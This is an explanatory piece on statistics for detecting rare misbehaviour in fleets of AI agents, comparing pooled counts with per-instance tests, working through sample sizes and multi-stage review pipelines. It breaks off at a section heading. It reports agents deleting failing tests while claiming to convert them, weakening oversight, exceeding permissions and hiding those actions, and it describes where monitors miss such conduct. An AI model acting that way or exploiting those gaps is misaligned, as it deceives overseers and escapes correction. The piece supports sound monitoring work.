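# Pooled and Per-Instance Statistics for Detecting Rare Misbehaviour in Fleets of AI Agents

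## The monitoring problem as a hypothesis test

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools to edit files, run commands, search the web and send messages. Companies usually run more than one copy. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A *fleet* is all the deployed copies of an agent that one operator monitors. Each copy is an *instance*, with its own users, tasks and monitoring record.

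An agent can behave well on nearly every task but occasionally delete a test it could not pass or weaken a safeguard that blocked it. The operator of a fleet has thousands of monitoring records to search for such behaviour, and two obvious ways to use them. A *per-instance test* examines each instance's record separately and raises an alarm if any one looks bad enough. A *pooled statistic* combines the records into a single number, such as the total number of suspicious sessions. The same data can raise an alarm under one method and not the other. The theory of hypothesis testing, whose central result dates from 1933, addresses which method is more likely to detect rare misbehaviour.

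### How operators monitor a fleet

The unit of monitoring is the *session*, one task or conversation that an instance carries out. A *monitor* gives each session a suspicion score. Some monitors are fixed rules, such as flagging any command that deletes a backup, and some are probes, small classifiers that work on the agent's internal activations. Many are language models that read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as now common practice.

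The form of the score varies. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, the monitor estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that each transcript deserves a flag. *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a severity scale from 1 to 10. Either way, the operator picks a threshold, and a session whose score exceeds it becomes a *flag*.

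A monitor's *sensitivity* at a given threshold is the share of misbehaving sessions that it flags. Its *baseline flag rate*, also known as the false-positive rate, is the share of benign sessions that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so operators commonly fix the baseline flag rate and accept the resulting sensitivity. METR chose its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%, which is workable in an experiment but would produce more flagged sessions than reviewers could handle in a large deployment.

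*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the usual arrangement: monitors read the transcripts of actions that agents have already taken, and human reviewers examine only the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response. In Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, a language-model supervisor watching the company's internal coding agents produced about 10,000 positives a week. A second model discarded the common kinds of false positive, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 transcripts a week. The volume has since grown. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on later disclosures that include Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, put it at roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one or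 two in every thousand transcripts, with people reading about 50 of those flagged.

Most of those flags are presumably false positives. A monitor has little to go on besides the transcript, and transcripts of acceptable behaviour can look a lot like transcripts of misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce, describes a coding agent that said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that kept failing. An agent whose user asked it to remove an obsolete test would leave a rather similar transcript, so a monitor sensitive enough to catch the first agent will sometimes flag the second.

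*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million benign actions. When real misbehaviour is rare, even a rate that sounds low can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Monitoring needs statistics because people read only a tiny fraction of the flags, and reading a flag does not always show whether misbehaviour occurred. If people could read every flag and recognise misbehaviour on sight, one confirmed case would show that it had occurred, and statistics would be nearly unnecessary. In Zhang's study, which ran a language-model judge over 8,600 real coding sessions, the judge had to mark whether a behaviour was present and whether the verdict was a tough call. The remaining evidence is the number of flags and where they fall.

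### A running example

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 instances, and each handles 10 sessions a day for 10 days. That is 100 sessions per instance and one million across the fleet. The monitor flags 1 benign session in 1,000, which is at the low end of the flag rate reported at Anthropic. If nothing is wrong, the operator should expect 0.1 flags per instance and 1,000 across the fleet.

Now consider two ways for something to be wrong.

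- **Case A.** Every instance's flag rate rises by 10%, from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1.1 in 1,000. Each instance now has 0.11 expected flags and the fleet has 1,100.
- **Case B.** The monitor flags one instance in 10% of its sessions, so that this instance has 10 expected flags. The other 9,999 are benign and have 999.9 expected flags between them, for a fleet total of about 1,010.

*Excess flags* are the flags beyond the number expected from benign sessions alone. Case A has 100 of them, an average of 0.01 per instance. Case B has about 10, all from one instance. The number of misbehaving sessions this implies depends on the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor catches half of all misbehaving sessions, there are about 200 among the million sessions in Case A and about 20 in Case B. A reviewer who picked flags at random would find an excess flag about once in 11 tries in Case A and once in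 100 in Case B.

The actual number of flags will differ from the expected number, and the operator needs a model of how far it strays. For rare events among many opportunities the standard choice is the Poisson distribution. If a count has expected value λ, the probability that it equals x is

P(X = x) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

If each of n sessions independently has a probability p of drawing a flag, the number of flags follows the binomial distribution. The Poisson formula is the limit of that distribution as n grows and p shrinks with np = λ held constant. For a benign instance, the two distributions are almost identical. The exact chance of a clean record over 100 sessions is 0.999^100, and the Poisson value is e^(−0.1); both round to 0.9048. The approximation is less accurate for the bad instance in Case B, where the standard deviation is 3.0 flags under the binomial and 3.2 under the Poisson,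 but the difference is too small to matter here.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a fleet total with mean 1,000 has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, whose mean is the sum of their means, so the same formula applies to one instance, a hundred or the whole fleet.

In a healthy fleet with 0.1 expected flags per instance, about 9,048 of the 10,000 instances will finish the ten days with no flags, about 905 will have one, and about 45 will have two. One or two instances will probably have three or more, at least thirty times the expected number, without having misbehaved.

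### Null, alternative, size and power

A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed before the data arrive, that sorts every possible outcome into "alarm" or "no alarm". The *null* is the hypothesis that no misbehaviour occurs. In the example, each instance's count under the null is an independent Poisson variable with mean 0.1. The *alternative* is the specific pattern of misbehaviour, such as Case A, that the operator tests the null against.

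Two probabilities measure how good the rule is. The *size* of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the null is true, and its *power* is the probability that it raises an alarm when the alternative is true. Size and power describe the verdict on the whole body of data, whereas the monitor's two rates describe single sessions. For example, suppose the rule is to raise an alarm if the monitor flags anything at all. With a baseline flag rate of 0.1%, the chance of no flags in a million benign sessions is e^(−1,000), so the size of this test is practically 1. Its power is also practically 1, but the test is useless because it is almost certain to raise an alarm under either hypothesis.

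Size and power have to be judged together. A rule that never raises an alarm has size 0 and power 0. A rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability 5% has size 5% and power 5%, so a useful rule of that size needs power above 5%. The usual approach is to fix the size at a level the operator can tolerate, perhaps 1% or 5%, and then make the power as high as possible.

Hypotheses are also either simple or composite. A *simple* hypothesis specifies the probability of every possible data set. The null of the running example and Case A are both simple. A *composite* hypothesis covers a set of simple hypotheses. For example, "every instance's flag rate has risen by some amount" is composite because the amount is unspecified. Case B is also composite because the bad instance is unspecified, so it covers 10,000 simple alternatives, one for each instance.

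### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the best possible test of a simple null against a simple alternative. Neyman later recalled that the question had taken them about five years, and admitted with some embarrassment that by the late 1960s it looked like an exercise for a beginning undergraduate.

The *likelihood ratio* is p₁(x) / p₀(x), where p₁(x) is the probability of the data x under the alternative and p₀(x) is their probability under the null. The likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when this ratio is above a cutoff k and raises none when it is below k. The operator chooses k to give the test the desired size, α.

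**The lemma:** among all tests of size α or less, none has more power than the likelihood-ratio test of size α.

Each data set x that the operator puts on the alarm list adds p₀(x) to the test's size, which is its false-alarm probability, and p₁(x) to its power. To get the most power from a limited size, the operator adds data sets in descending order of the likelihood ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), until the size reaches its limit.

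The proof makes this precise in a few lines. Let T*(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm on seeing x: 1 where p₁(x) > k p₀(x), and 0 where p₁(x) < k p₀(x). Where the two sides are equal, the test may toss a weighted coin, which lets it reach size α exactly even when the data are whole-number counts. Let T(x) be the same probability for any rival test of size at most α. Then for every x,

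[T*(x) − T(x)] × [p₁(x) − k p₀(x)] ≥ 0.

If the second bracket is positive, T*(x) is 1 and T(x) cannot exceed it, so neither factor is negative. If the second bracket is negative, T*(x) is 0 and T(x) cannot be lower, so neither factor is positive. If it is zero, so is the product. Now add up over all x. Summing T(x) p₁(x) gives the power of the rival test and summing T(x) p₀(x) gives its size, and likewise for T*. The result is

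power of T* − power of T ≥ k × (α − size of T).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because k is not negative and the rival's size is at most α. So T* has at least as much power as T, which is what the lemma claims. ∎

Suppose the operator watches a single instance and wants to tell whether it is benign (mean 0.1 flags) or the bad instance in Case B (mean 10). Dividing the Poisson probability of x flags for the bad instance by that for a benign one gives a likelihood ratio of e^(−9.9) × 100^x, so each further flag multiplies the ratio by 100. Zero flags favour the null by about 20,000 to 1, but two flags favour it by only 2 to 1. Three flags favour the alternative by about 50 to 1, and four by about 5,000 to 1. Because the ratio rises with every flag, the most powerful test for this instance raises an alarm when the count is high enough.

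For a fleet, x is the joint data, the whole list of 10,000 counts. A per-instance test and a cutoff on the total are both rules for sorting such lists into alarm and no alarm. The lemma covers every such rule, and for a given simple alternative, the likelihood ratio of the entire list does at least as well as any of them. The operator can therefore choose between pooling and separate testing by writing down the alternative, working out the ratio and seeing what it depends on. If it depends only on the total, the total is a *sufficient statistic* for the comparison, and the rest of the list adds no information.

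### What the lemma takes for granted

The guarantee is only as good as p₀ and p₁, and the lemma needs both in full. In practice operators know neither exactly.

Under the null hypothesis, the running example assumes that every instance has the same baseline flag rate of 1 in 1,000 and that sessions are independent. Real rates vary with the kind of work. Zhang's judge found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens review or oversight without permission, in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and in none of the 3,671 scored sessions from Transluce's own traffic. The study measured misbehaviour, not false positives, but an operator who used one population's rate to predict the other's would be badly wrong.

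The alternative hypothesis is harder still because it depends on the monitor's sensitivity, which operators estimate using synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Anthropic's supervisor caught 91% of 187 such transcripts in one set and all 37 in another. In the AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

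Composite alternatives are therefore the normal situation. Sometimes the same test is the most powerful one against every alternative in the range, so the operator does not need to know which one holds. Statisticians call such a test *uniformly most powerful*. The single instance above has such a test because, for any mean above 0.1, the likelihood ratio rises with the count. The operator therefore raises an alarm at high counts whether the bad instance would average 10 flags or 2. Where no such test exists, the operator can average over the alternatives. In Case B, for example, the operator can assume that the culprit is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 instances. The composite alternative then becomes a single probability distribution, to which the lemma applies, and "power" means the average power over all the possible culprits. However, a test tuned to one pattern of misbehaviour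 may be weak against another.

The lemma also identifies the best test only for the data used. A flag records that a score passed the threshold but not by how much, so the best test on flags may well be worse than the best test on the raw scores. The lemma also assumes that the amount of data is fixed in advance, here at ten days' worth. An operator who checks every evening and stops at the first bad result is running a different test, with a larger size.

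### Detecting misbehaviour and locating it

So far the only possible results have been "alarm" and "no alarm" for the fleet as a whole. Choosing between them is *detection*. An operator who gets an alarm will also want to know which instance is misbehaving. This second problem, *localisation*, has 10,000 possible answers even when only one instance is at fault. It also introduces another kind of error, because a test can correctly detect misbehaviour in the fleet but identify the wrong instance.

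Zhang's study was intended partly to help monitor whether misbehaviour becomes more or less common over time, which requires only an overall rate. It was also intended to help identify particular sessions for closer study, and an overall rate does not help with that.

In Case B of the running example, the operator's main task is localisation. Only one instance is bad, presumably because of something about its users, tasks or instructions, and the operator can shut it down while the other 9,999 keep working. In Case A, every instance has changed by the same small amount, so there is no single bad instance to find, and the one with the most flags has the most only by chance. The sensible response is to look for a shared cause, such as a new version of the model or a change to its instructions, and withdraw it from all the instances.

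An operator cannot tell from a fleet-total alarm which of these situations has arisen. A per-instance alarm identifies the instance that triggered it, which helps an operator who has to act on it. But the lemma compares tests by their power to detect misbehaviour, not to locate it, so a test that does not identify an instance can still be the better detector.

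## Identical instances: why the total count is the best statistic

In Case A, every instance's flag rate rises by the same 10%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies directly, and the likelihood ratio of the list of counts depends only on the fleet total.

### The likelihood ratio for the whole fleet

Let n be the number of instances, x₁, …, xₙ their flag counts and t the total. If the counts are independent Poisson variables with the same mean λ, the probability of the whole list is the product of n Poisson probabilities:

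P(x₁, …, xₙ) = e^(−nλ) λ^t / (x₁! x₂! ⋯ xₙ!)

To compare a raised mean λ₁ with the baseline λ₀, divide one such expression by the other. The factorials are the same in both, so they cancel:

likelihood ratio = e^(−n(λ₁ − λ₀)) × (λ₁/λ₀)^t

In Case A, n(λ₁ − λ₀) is 100 and λ₁/λ₀ is 1.1, so the likelihood ratio is e^(−100) × 1.1^t. Each flag multiplies it by 1.1, whichever instance the flag comes from. A total of 1,000 favours the null by about 109 to 1, a total of 1,049 is roughly neutral, and a total of 1,100 favours Case A by about 127 to 1. A single flag is weak evidence because ten out of eleven flags in Case A would have occurred anyway.

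The likelihood ratio is therefore the same whether 1,100 instances have one flag each or a single instance has all 1,100. Both hypotheses make the second pattern extremely improbable, but it is still 127 times more probable under Case A than under the null. A sensible operator would conclude that neither hypothesis was true. The likelihood ratio can't show this, because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

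### The total and its allocation

Multiplying and dividing the joint probability by t! and n^t splits it into two factors:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = [e^(−nλ) (nλ)^t / t!] × [t! / (x₁! ⋯ xₙ!) × (1/n)^t]

The first bracket is the Poisson probability that the fleet total equals t. The second is the multinomial probability of this particular allocation of the t flags if each flag is assigned to one of the n instances at random, with all n equally likely. The common mean λ appears only in the first bracket.

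If two identical instances have three flags between them, the chance that all three are on the first instance is 1/8, and the chance that exactly two are is 3/8. These probabilities are the same whether each instance averages 0.1 flags or 100, so given the total, the way the flags are split between instances carries no information about the average.

A statistic is *sufficient* for an unknown quantity if, given the statistic's value, the distribution of the data does not depend on that quantity. Pati (2016), in the lecture notes *Sufficiency*, explains the idea through faked data. Suppose an operator loses the list of 10,000 counts but remembers the total. Without knowing λ, the operator can take that many flags, assign each flag to an instance at random, and obtain a list with exactly the same distribution as the lost one. The faked list is therefore as useful as the original for learning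 about λ. MIT's lecture notes *Sufficient Statistics. Factorization Theorem* describe the part of the data left over after the sufficient statistic as "pure noise".

The same argument applies to tests. According to UW-Madison's *Neyman-Pearson lemma and monotone likelihood ratio* (2019), any test has a counterpart that uses only the sufficient statistic and has the same power. For each possible total t, the counterpart's alarm probability is the average of the original test's alarm probability over all the ways of allocating t flags among the instances. This average can be computed without knowing λ because the allocation probabilities do not depend on it.

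The same reasoning applies to a per-instance rule that raises an alarm when any instance has five or more flags. If 1,000 flags land at random on 10,000 instances, the chance that some instance gets at least five is about 1 in 1,300. With 1,100 flags it is about 1 in 820. The operator could replace the rule with a lottery that adds up the flags and raises an alarm with probability 1/1,300 if the total is 1,000, 1/820 if it is 1,100, and so on for every other total. The lottery is a poor test, and against a common rise in the flag rate the per-instance rule is no better, because the two have identical size and power.

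### One cutoff for every common increase

Case A fixes the rise at 10%, but no operator would know its size in advance. As with a single instance, the best test is the same for every size of rise, because (λ₁/λ₀)^t grows with t for any λ₁ above λ₀. A family of distributions has a *monotone likelihood ratio* in t if the likelihood ratio grows with t for every such pair of parameter values. Karlin and Rubin (1956) studied decisions in such families in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, and the main result on testing is now called the Karlin–Rubin theorem.

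To test whether the common mean is at most λ₀ or above it, we can raise an alarm when the fleet's total count exceeds a cutoff c, chosen to give the test size α when the mean is exactly λ₀. By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, no test of size α or less has more power than this one against any common mean above λ₀.

The proof applies the lemma to one alternative at a time. For any λ₁ above λ₀, the most powerful test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is high, which means when t is high. The cutoff on t depends only on λ₀ and the required size, so every choice of λ₁ gives the same test. A mean below λ₀ makes a high total less likely, so the false-alarm probability stays at or below α across the whole null.

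The operator can therefore set the cutoff without knowing how often the agent misbehaves or how sensitive the monitor is, but still needs to know the baseline.

### Case A with the total count

Under the null, the total has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 31.6. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.326 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cutoff is 1,000 + 2.326 × 31.6 ≈ 1,073.6. In Case A, the mean is 1,100 and the standard deviation is 33.2, so the cutoff is 26.4 flags, or 0.80 standard deviations, below the mean. Under the normal approximation, the total exceeds the cutoff about 79% of the time.

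The Poisson distribution itself gives nearly the same answer. An alarm at 1,075 flags or more has a size of 0.98% and a power of 78%. Lowering the threshold to 1,074 would raise the size to 1.07%, just over the 1% limit. The theorem allows a random decision at the boundary, so the operator could reach exactly 1% by randomly raising an alarm about one time in five when the total is 1,074. That would add only about 0.2 percentage points of power, and few people would want to explain a randomly triggered alarm to a colleague.

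Other fleet-level statistics can be nearly as powerful as the total count. If the operator counts the instances with at least one flag, the best 1% test has about 75% power. The test loses a little power because an instance with three flags counts the same as an instance with one, but few instances have more than one flag.

### Case A with separate tests

Now suppose the operator tests each instance's own record. If the test statistic were continuous, each test could have a size of exactly 1%, and running 10,000 tests on a benign fleet would produce 100 false alarms on average. The chance of no false alarms would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

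A benign instance has at least one flag with probability 9.5% and at least two with probability 0.47%. Because flag counts are whole numbers, a test of size 1% or less must require at least two flags, and the expected number of false alarms is 47. A *p-value* is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) notes that for Poisson counts it falls below any level u with probability at most u. When data are discrete, that probability can be well below u, as it is here, but 47 false alarms every ten days is still far too many for a test that is supposed to give a healthy fleet a 99% chance of no false alarms.

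The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted size by the number of tests. For a fleet-level size of 1% and 10,000 instances, each test gets a size of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. This works because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01. The bound holds even if the instances are correlated.

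Xianyang Zhang (2026) points out in *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference* that the correction is only slightly conservative when there are many independent tests. If the p-values are continuous, the actual size is 4.88% at a nominal 5%, and 0.995% at a nominal 1%. The correction becomes overcautious when the tests are positively correlated.

For the running example, the cutoff follows from the Poisson distribution with mean 0.1:

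- P(4 flags or more) = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high.
- P(5 flags or more) = 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is below one in a million.

An instance must therefore collect five flags, fifty times its expected number, before the test alerts the operator. In Case A the mean is 0.11 flags per instance, and the probability that an instance collects five or more is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Over 10,000 instances, the test's power is 0.12%, compared with 78% for the total count.

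The comparison is slightly unfair, because the five-flag rule uses only 0.08 percentage points of its 1% false-alarm allowance. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) proposes a modified Bonferroni correction, based on the actual distribution of the discrete p-values, which is always at least as powerful as the ordinary one. It does not help here, because lowering the threshold to four flags would give the fleet a false-alarm probability of 3.8%. A randomised rule could use the full allowance by always raising an alarm at five flags and raising one about a quarter of the time when an instance has exactly four. The size is then 1%, but the power is still only about 1.5%. The restriction to whole-number thresholds therefore accounts for a small part of the gap, and most of it comes from looking only at the instances with the most flags.

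The expected number of instances at each count shows where the evidence is:

| Flags on an instance | Healthy fleet | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,048 | 8,958 |
| 1 | 905 | 985 |
| 2 | 45 | 54 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 or more | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The biggest change is that about 80 more instances have a single flag. One flag is unremarkable for any particular instance and falls below a per-instance cutoff of five, but the total count includes all of these flags.

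The pattern is similar for other increases shared by all instances. The pooled test below raises an alarm at 1,075 flags across the fleet, and the per-instance test raises one at five flags on any single instance.

| Rise in every instance's flag rate | Expected total | Pooled power | Per-instance power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,050 | 22% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 78% | 0.12% |
| 15% | 1,150 | 99% | 0.15% |
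| 100% | 2,000 | nearly 100% | 2.2% |
| 400% | 5,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |

Every instance's flag rate would have to rise almost fivefold for the separate tests to detect the change as often as the total detects a 10% rise. The pooled test is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test of the same size on the same counts does better, but it still misses a 5% rise more than three times out of four.

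Separate tests are also weak against small, widespread effects in data other than Poisson counts. In simulations by Xianyang Zhang, 250 of 500 normally distributed measurements had their means shifted by half a standard deviation. The Bonferroni test detected this about 10% of the time, compared with 57% for a test based on the sum of the squared measurements. *STATS 300C* (Lin, 2025), notes from a Stanford course taught by Emmanuel Candès, gives an example in which 2,400 of a million measurements are shifted by 1.1 standard deviations. The Bonferroni test's power there is about 6%, barely above its false-positive rate of 5%, because the largest measurement is probably an unshifted one.

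Summing squares makes sense when the shifts could go in either direction. If the analyst knows they can only go up, as with excess flags, a plain sum is better. In the simulation with 500 measurements, the shifts would move the plain sum by 5.6 standard deviations, enough for near-certain detection.

### How fast misses fall

The *Chernoff–Stein lemma* describes what happens as the data accumulate. It uses the *relative entropy* between the two hypotheses, which for a single session is

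D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(y) ln [P₀(y) / P₁(y)]

where y is either "flag" or "no flag", P₀ is the distribution under the null and P₁ the distribution under the alternative. It measures how strongly an average benign session favours the null, on a logarithmic scale. In Case A,

D = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0011) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9989) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

Suppose the operator fixes the size of the test and collects N independent sessions. By the lemma, the lowest achievable probability of a miss falls roughly as e^(−ND). More exactly, its logarithm divided by N approaches −D as N grows, whether the size is 1% or 10%.

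MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* proves this using the likelihood ratio. In a healthy fleet, the logarithm of P₀/P₁ over all N sessions will be close to ND, by the law of large numbers. Suppose the operator raises an alarm only when this logarithm is at or below N(D − δ), for some small δ. A healthy fleet will then nearly always pass. A miss occurs when the data pass even though the alternative is true. Every data set that passes is at least e^(N(D−δ)) times as probable under the null as under the alternative. The null probabilities of these data sets add up to at most 1, so the probability of a miss is at most e^(−N(D−δ)). The other half of the proof shows that no test can achieve a faster rate.

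Pooling n instances multiplies the number of sessions, and therefore the exponent, by n. After ten days, one instance has an exponent of 0.00047, and the best possible test of size 1% on its record has a power of only 1.14% against Case A. The fleet of 10,000 has an exponent of 4.7. A single instance would have to run for 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to provide as much evidence.

The exponent is a poor guide to the probability of a miss, though. In Case A, e^(−4.7) is 0.9%, but the pooled test misses 22% of the time. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, give an example with 50 observations of events whose probability is either 0.6 or 0.25. With false alarms capped at 0.76%, the best test misses 0.3% of the time, but the exponent alone gives about one in a million. They also describe Strassen's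 correction, which grows with the square root of the sample size. For the running example, it adds about 7.0 to the logarithm of the miss probability, more than the 4.7 that the main term subtracts, so ten days of data are too few for the formula to be useful.

The pooled test's miss rate falls exponentially with more data. With the cutoff recalculated, the test misses Case A about 2% of the time after the fleet runs for 20 days and about 0.13% of the time after 30 days.

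### What "identical" has to mean

The argument for the total rests on three assumptions about the instances.

Every instance must have the same baseline, which is the number of flags expected when it is benign. This requires the same workload and the same false-positive rate. If the baselines differ, the best statistic may have to give some instances' flags more weight than others'.

A session must have the same chance of containing misbehaviour that the monitor flags, whichever instance runs it. Outcomes can still differ between instances. If the monitor catches half of all misbehaving sessions, Case A has about 200 misbehaving sessions among 10,000 instances, so at least about 9,800 instances never misbehave during the ten days. They still count as identical, because any of them could have misbehaved. Case B breaks this assumption.

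Copies of one model share the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy and could plausibly raise the misbehaviour rate of each one slightly. But the copies have different users and tasks, and a flaw that only certain tasks bring out could leave the rate unchanged in most of them.

**Independence.** Once the rates are fixed, a flag on one session must not change the probability of a flag on another. A shared cause, such as an update to the monitor, can move thousands of counts together, and the total then varies more than the Poisson distribution allows. Correlation also changes the Chernoff–Stein rate. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) extends the lemma to correlated data and to hypotheses that cover many distributions. In general, the exponent is then no longer the relative entropy of a single observation, and calculating it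 requires longer and longer blocks of data. An operator with correlated sessions therefore cannot simply multiply one session's exponent by a million.

The total cannot show whether these assumptions hold. Pati warns that an analyst may discard everything except the sufficient statistic only if the model is correct, because the discarded data are needed to detect correlated observations or unequal rates. The way flags are spread across instances adds no information about the common rate, but it is the natural place to look for differences between instances. If 1,100 flags landed at random on 10,000 instances, about 54 instances would have exactly two. The chance of any instance having ten or more would be less than one in a trillion, so an operator who found one should stop treating the instances as identical. The full list of counts is therefore worth keeping even when the alarm depends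 only on its sum.

### Acting on a pooled alarm

A pooled alarm does not identify an instance to stop. In Case A the list of counts doesn't either, because a flag on an instance with three flags is no more likely to be an excess flag than a flag on an instance with one.

Suppose the operator responds to the alarm by shutting down every instance with two or more flags. In Case A that would be about 56 instances, or 0.56% of the fleet. Future misbehaviour would fall by 0.56%, as much as if the operator had picked 56 instances at random.

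## How many sessions a rare behaviour requires, and what zero alerts show

With a million sessions, the total count detects Case A's 200 or so misbehaving sessions about 78% of the time. An operator may well care about much rarer behaviour. The number of sessions needed to detect misbehaviour rises much faster than its rate falls, unless the monitor almost never flags a benign session.

### The sample-size formula

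Let e be the fraction of sessions that misbehave, f the monitor's baseline flag rate and t its sensitivity. (In the previous section t was the fleet total.) The overall flag rate is

(1 − e) f + e t = f + e(t − f).

Over N sessions, misbehaviour adds N e (t − f) flags to the N f that the operator expects without it. To be detectable, this excess has to be large compared with the random variation in the benign count, whose standard deviation is √(N f(1 − f)).

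The cutoff for a size of 1% is again 2.326 standard deviations above the benign mean. For 80% power, the mean under the alternative has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the cutoff. Call these two numbers z_size and z_power. The excess must equal their sum, measured in standard deviations:

N e (t − f) = (z_size + z_power) × √(N f(1 − f))

Solving for N gives

N = (z_size + z_power)² × f(1 − f) / [e² (t − f)²].

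In Case A (t = 0.5, f = 0.001 and e = 2 in 10,000), N is about 1.0 million. The formula slightly underestimates N because it uses the benign standard deviation on both sides of the cutoff. Allowing for the larger spread under the alternative hypothesis raises N to 1.03 million.

If the agent misbehaves half as often, N is 4.0 million, and the fleet in the running example has to run for 40 days instead of 10. A better monitor reduces N. Halving f cuts it roughly in half, and doubling t cuts it to about a quarter. The formula also treats f as known exactly, which is a strong assumption when the excess is only a tenth of the baseline.

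### Why false flags change the scaling

Suppose instead that the monitor never flags a benign session. One flag then proves misbehaviour, and the operator only has to wait for it. The chance of at least one flag in N sessions is 1 − (1 − et)^N, or about 1 − exp(−N e t), where exp is the exponential function. This reaches 80% when N e t = ln 5, so

N ≈ 1.61 / (e t).

For Case A's rate of misbehaviour, that is about 16,000 sessions, and halving e only doubles the number. The table assumes t = 0.5 and the running example's 100,000 sessions a day.

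| Misbehaving sessions | Sessions needed, f = 0.001 | Time | Sessions needed, no false flags | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 1.0 million | 10 days | 16,000 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 million | 40 days | 32,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 403 million | 11 years | 322,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 40 billion | 1,100 years | 3.2 million | 32 days |

If there are no false flags, a behaviour half as common takes twice as many sessions to detect, because the operator is waiting for a fixed number of events. When there are false flags, an excess rate half as large takes four times as many sessions to detect, because over N sessions the excess grows in proportion to N while the noise grows as √N, so the ratio of excess to noise grows only as √N.

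Whether the 1/e² rule applies depends on how f compares with et, the rate of true flags. A monitor that flags one benign session in a million is practically perfect for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, because nearly every flag is real. For a behaviour that occurs once in ten million sessions, the same monitor produces about 20 false flags for each true one, and the 1/e² rule applies again.

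Developers have reported some behaviours rare enough for this to matter. In April 2026, Anthropic described how its Claude Mythos Preview model sometimes worked around obstacles in ways its users had not allowed. The monitoring pipeline also found the model being dishonest about these actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 2 completions per million. Detecting an excess of 2 flags per million against a baseline of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2.5 billion completions, so an operator looking for such a behaviour has to examine the flags rather than just count them.

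### What a second review stage does

Suppose a second filter, like the one in Anthropic's pipeline, keeps a fraction a of the true flags and a fraction b of the false ones. Sensitivity then changes from t to a·t, and the baseline flag rate from f to b·f. The number of sessions needed, N, is roughly proportional to f/t², so the filter multiplies N by about b/a², which reduces it when a > √b.

Anthropic published rough values for both. Its second stage discards 95% of the first stage's positives, nearly all of which are presumably false, so b is about 0.05. When researchers planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four, which suggests a is about 0.8. The multiplier is then 0.08, and Case A would need 79,000 sessions instead of a million. But at that size the operator expects only four false flags, too few for the normal approximation.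 The Poisson distribution gives about 131,000 sessions, still less than a seventh of the original number, with an alarm at 14 flags.

With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from 28% to 99.5%. The break-even point is 22%, so the second stage would be slightly useful even at the bottom of the interval. The bigger problem is that *a* depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and both times the first stage flagged the exchange and the second stage dropped it. Anthropic thinks this happened because the second stage concentrates on high-risk pathways. The company also updates the filters regularly without measuring how each update affects sensitivity.

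The last stage is usually a human reviewer. In Case A, one flag in 11 is real, so a reviewer who always recognises misbehaviour has an 80% chance of finding at least one case in 17 randomly chosen flags. If the agent misbehaves in 1 session in 100,000, the reviewer needs to read about 323 flags for the same chance. At 50 flags a week, that takes less than seven weeks, compared with 11 years for counting.

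This only works because the hypothetical reviewer never condemns a benign flag. If the reviewer wrongly condemns 1 benign flag in 100, the whole pipeline has a baseline flag rate of 10 per million sessions. The last example has only 5 true flags per million, so most confirmed cases would be false, and the operator would again have to compare an excess with noise. Reviewers also dismiss true flags. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), people checking the environments used to train its models sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

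### What a flag discards

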